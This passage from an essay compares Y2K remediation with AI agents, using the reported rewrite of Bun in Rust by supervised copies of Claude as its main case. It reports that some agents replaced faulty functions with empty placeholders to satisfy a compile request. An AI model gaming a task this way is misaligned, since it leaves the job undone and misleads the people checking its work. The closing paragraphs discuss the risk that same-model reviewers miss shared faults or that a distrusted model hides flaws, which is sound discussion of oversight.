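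Owners of computer systems also had a strong reason to pay for their own Y2K repairs, because a company that could not send bills would lose income. An AI company would lose money and customers if its model caused a disaster, but most of the harm could fall on people who had never dealt with it. Some people think that customers, lawsuits and reputation give developers enough reason to be careful, while others want regulators to impose requirements. Y2K gives the second group some support, because even companies that would suffer from their own failures often waited until auditors, regulators or Visa pressed them. The Sheffield case also supports them, because the laboratory's mistake hurt its patients most.

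### AI agents as extra programmers

AI agents could supply labour that Y2K managers could not hire. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used them to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in a different programming language. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the rewrite took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result.

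The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Y2K repairs commonly cost about $1 a line, not adjusted for inflation, although changing a few dates is a different job from translating a whole program.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

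The agents also had trouble coordinating. About two minutes into the full run, they began interfering with each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible and later divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. When he asked them to make the program compile, or translate into a form a computer can run, some replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, which met the wording of the request without doing the job. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

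Writing the code took only about two days, followed by about 12 hours of fixing compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the remaining time went on making the program run, pass its tests and work on every type of computer, so testing still took a large share of the project, as it had in Y2K.

Bun already had the tests, and they worked equally well on the old and new code. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and had not been skipped, and read much of the new code beside the old. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a line of code both checked a result and updated a list of files. The new language removed the whole line from the version meant for users, so the list was updated only for developers.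 After accepting the rewrite, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous automated testing of parts of the program.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology described a medium-sized company with 12 million lines of code, about 22 times as many as Bun has, and expected 50 programmers to take almost three years to fix the dates alone. At the rate of the Bun rewrite, one supervisor could use agents to rewrite all of that code in about eight months for $3.7 million, if the company's tests were as good as Bun's. But some organisations preparing for Y2K had lost source code, and agents would not have known what the missing programs were supposed to do.

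The switch to post-quantum cryptography is better suited to AI agents, since they can search code for the old cryptographic methods and substitute published new ones. But they can't replace a chip in a machine that nobody can patch, or make an outside supplier change its systems on the same day.

For AI safety, agents would help most on work that people can check, such as closing security holes or building monitoring tools. Sumner could compare the new Bun with the old one, but a team trying to align a new kind of AI system has no earlier version that it knows to be right. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem describes the property that matters.

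Bun's reviewers were also the same model as the writers. They caught real bugs, but a second copy might miss the same bugs as the first, much as a backup controller of the same design failed along with the main one. The danger is greater if people are worried about the model itself, because it could help hide the fault it was asked to find. Some researchers would still hand much of the safety work to AI and have people and weaker but better-understood models check it. Others answer that checking research can be as hard as doing it, in which case 64 agents would mostly add to the backlog for the few people able to judge their work.
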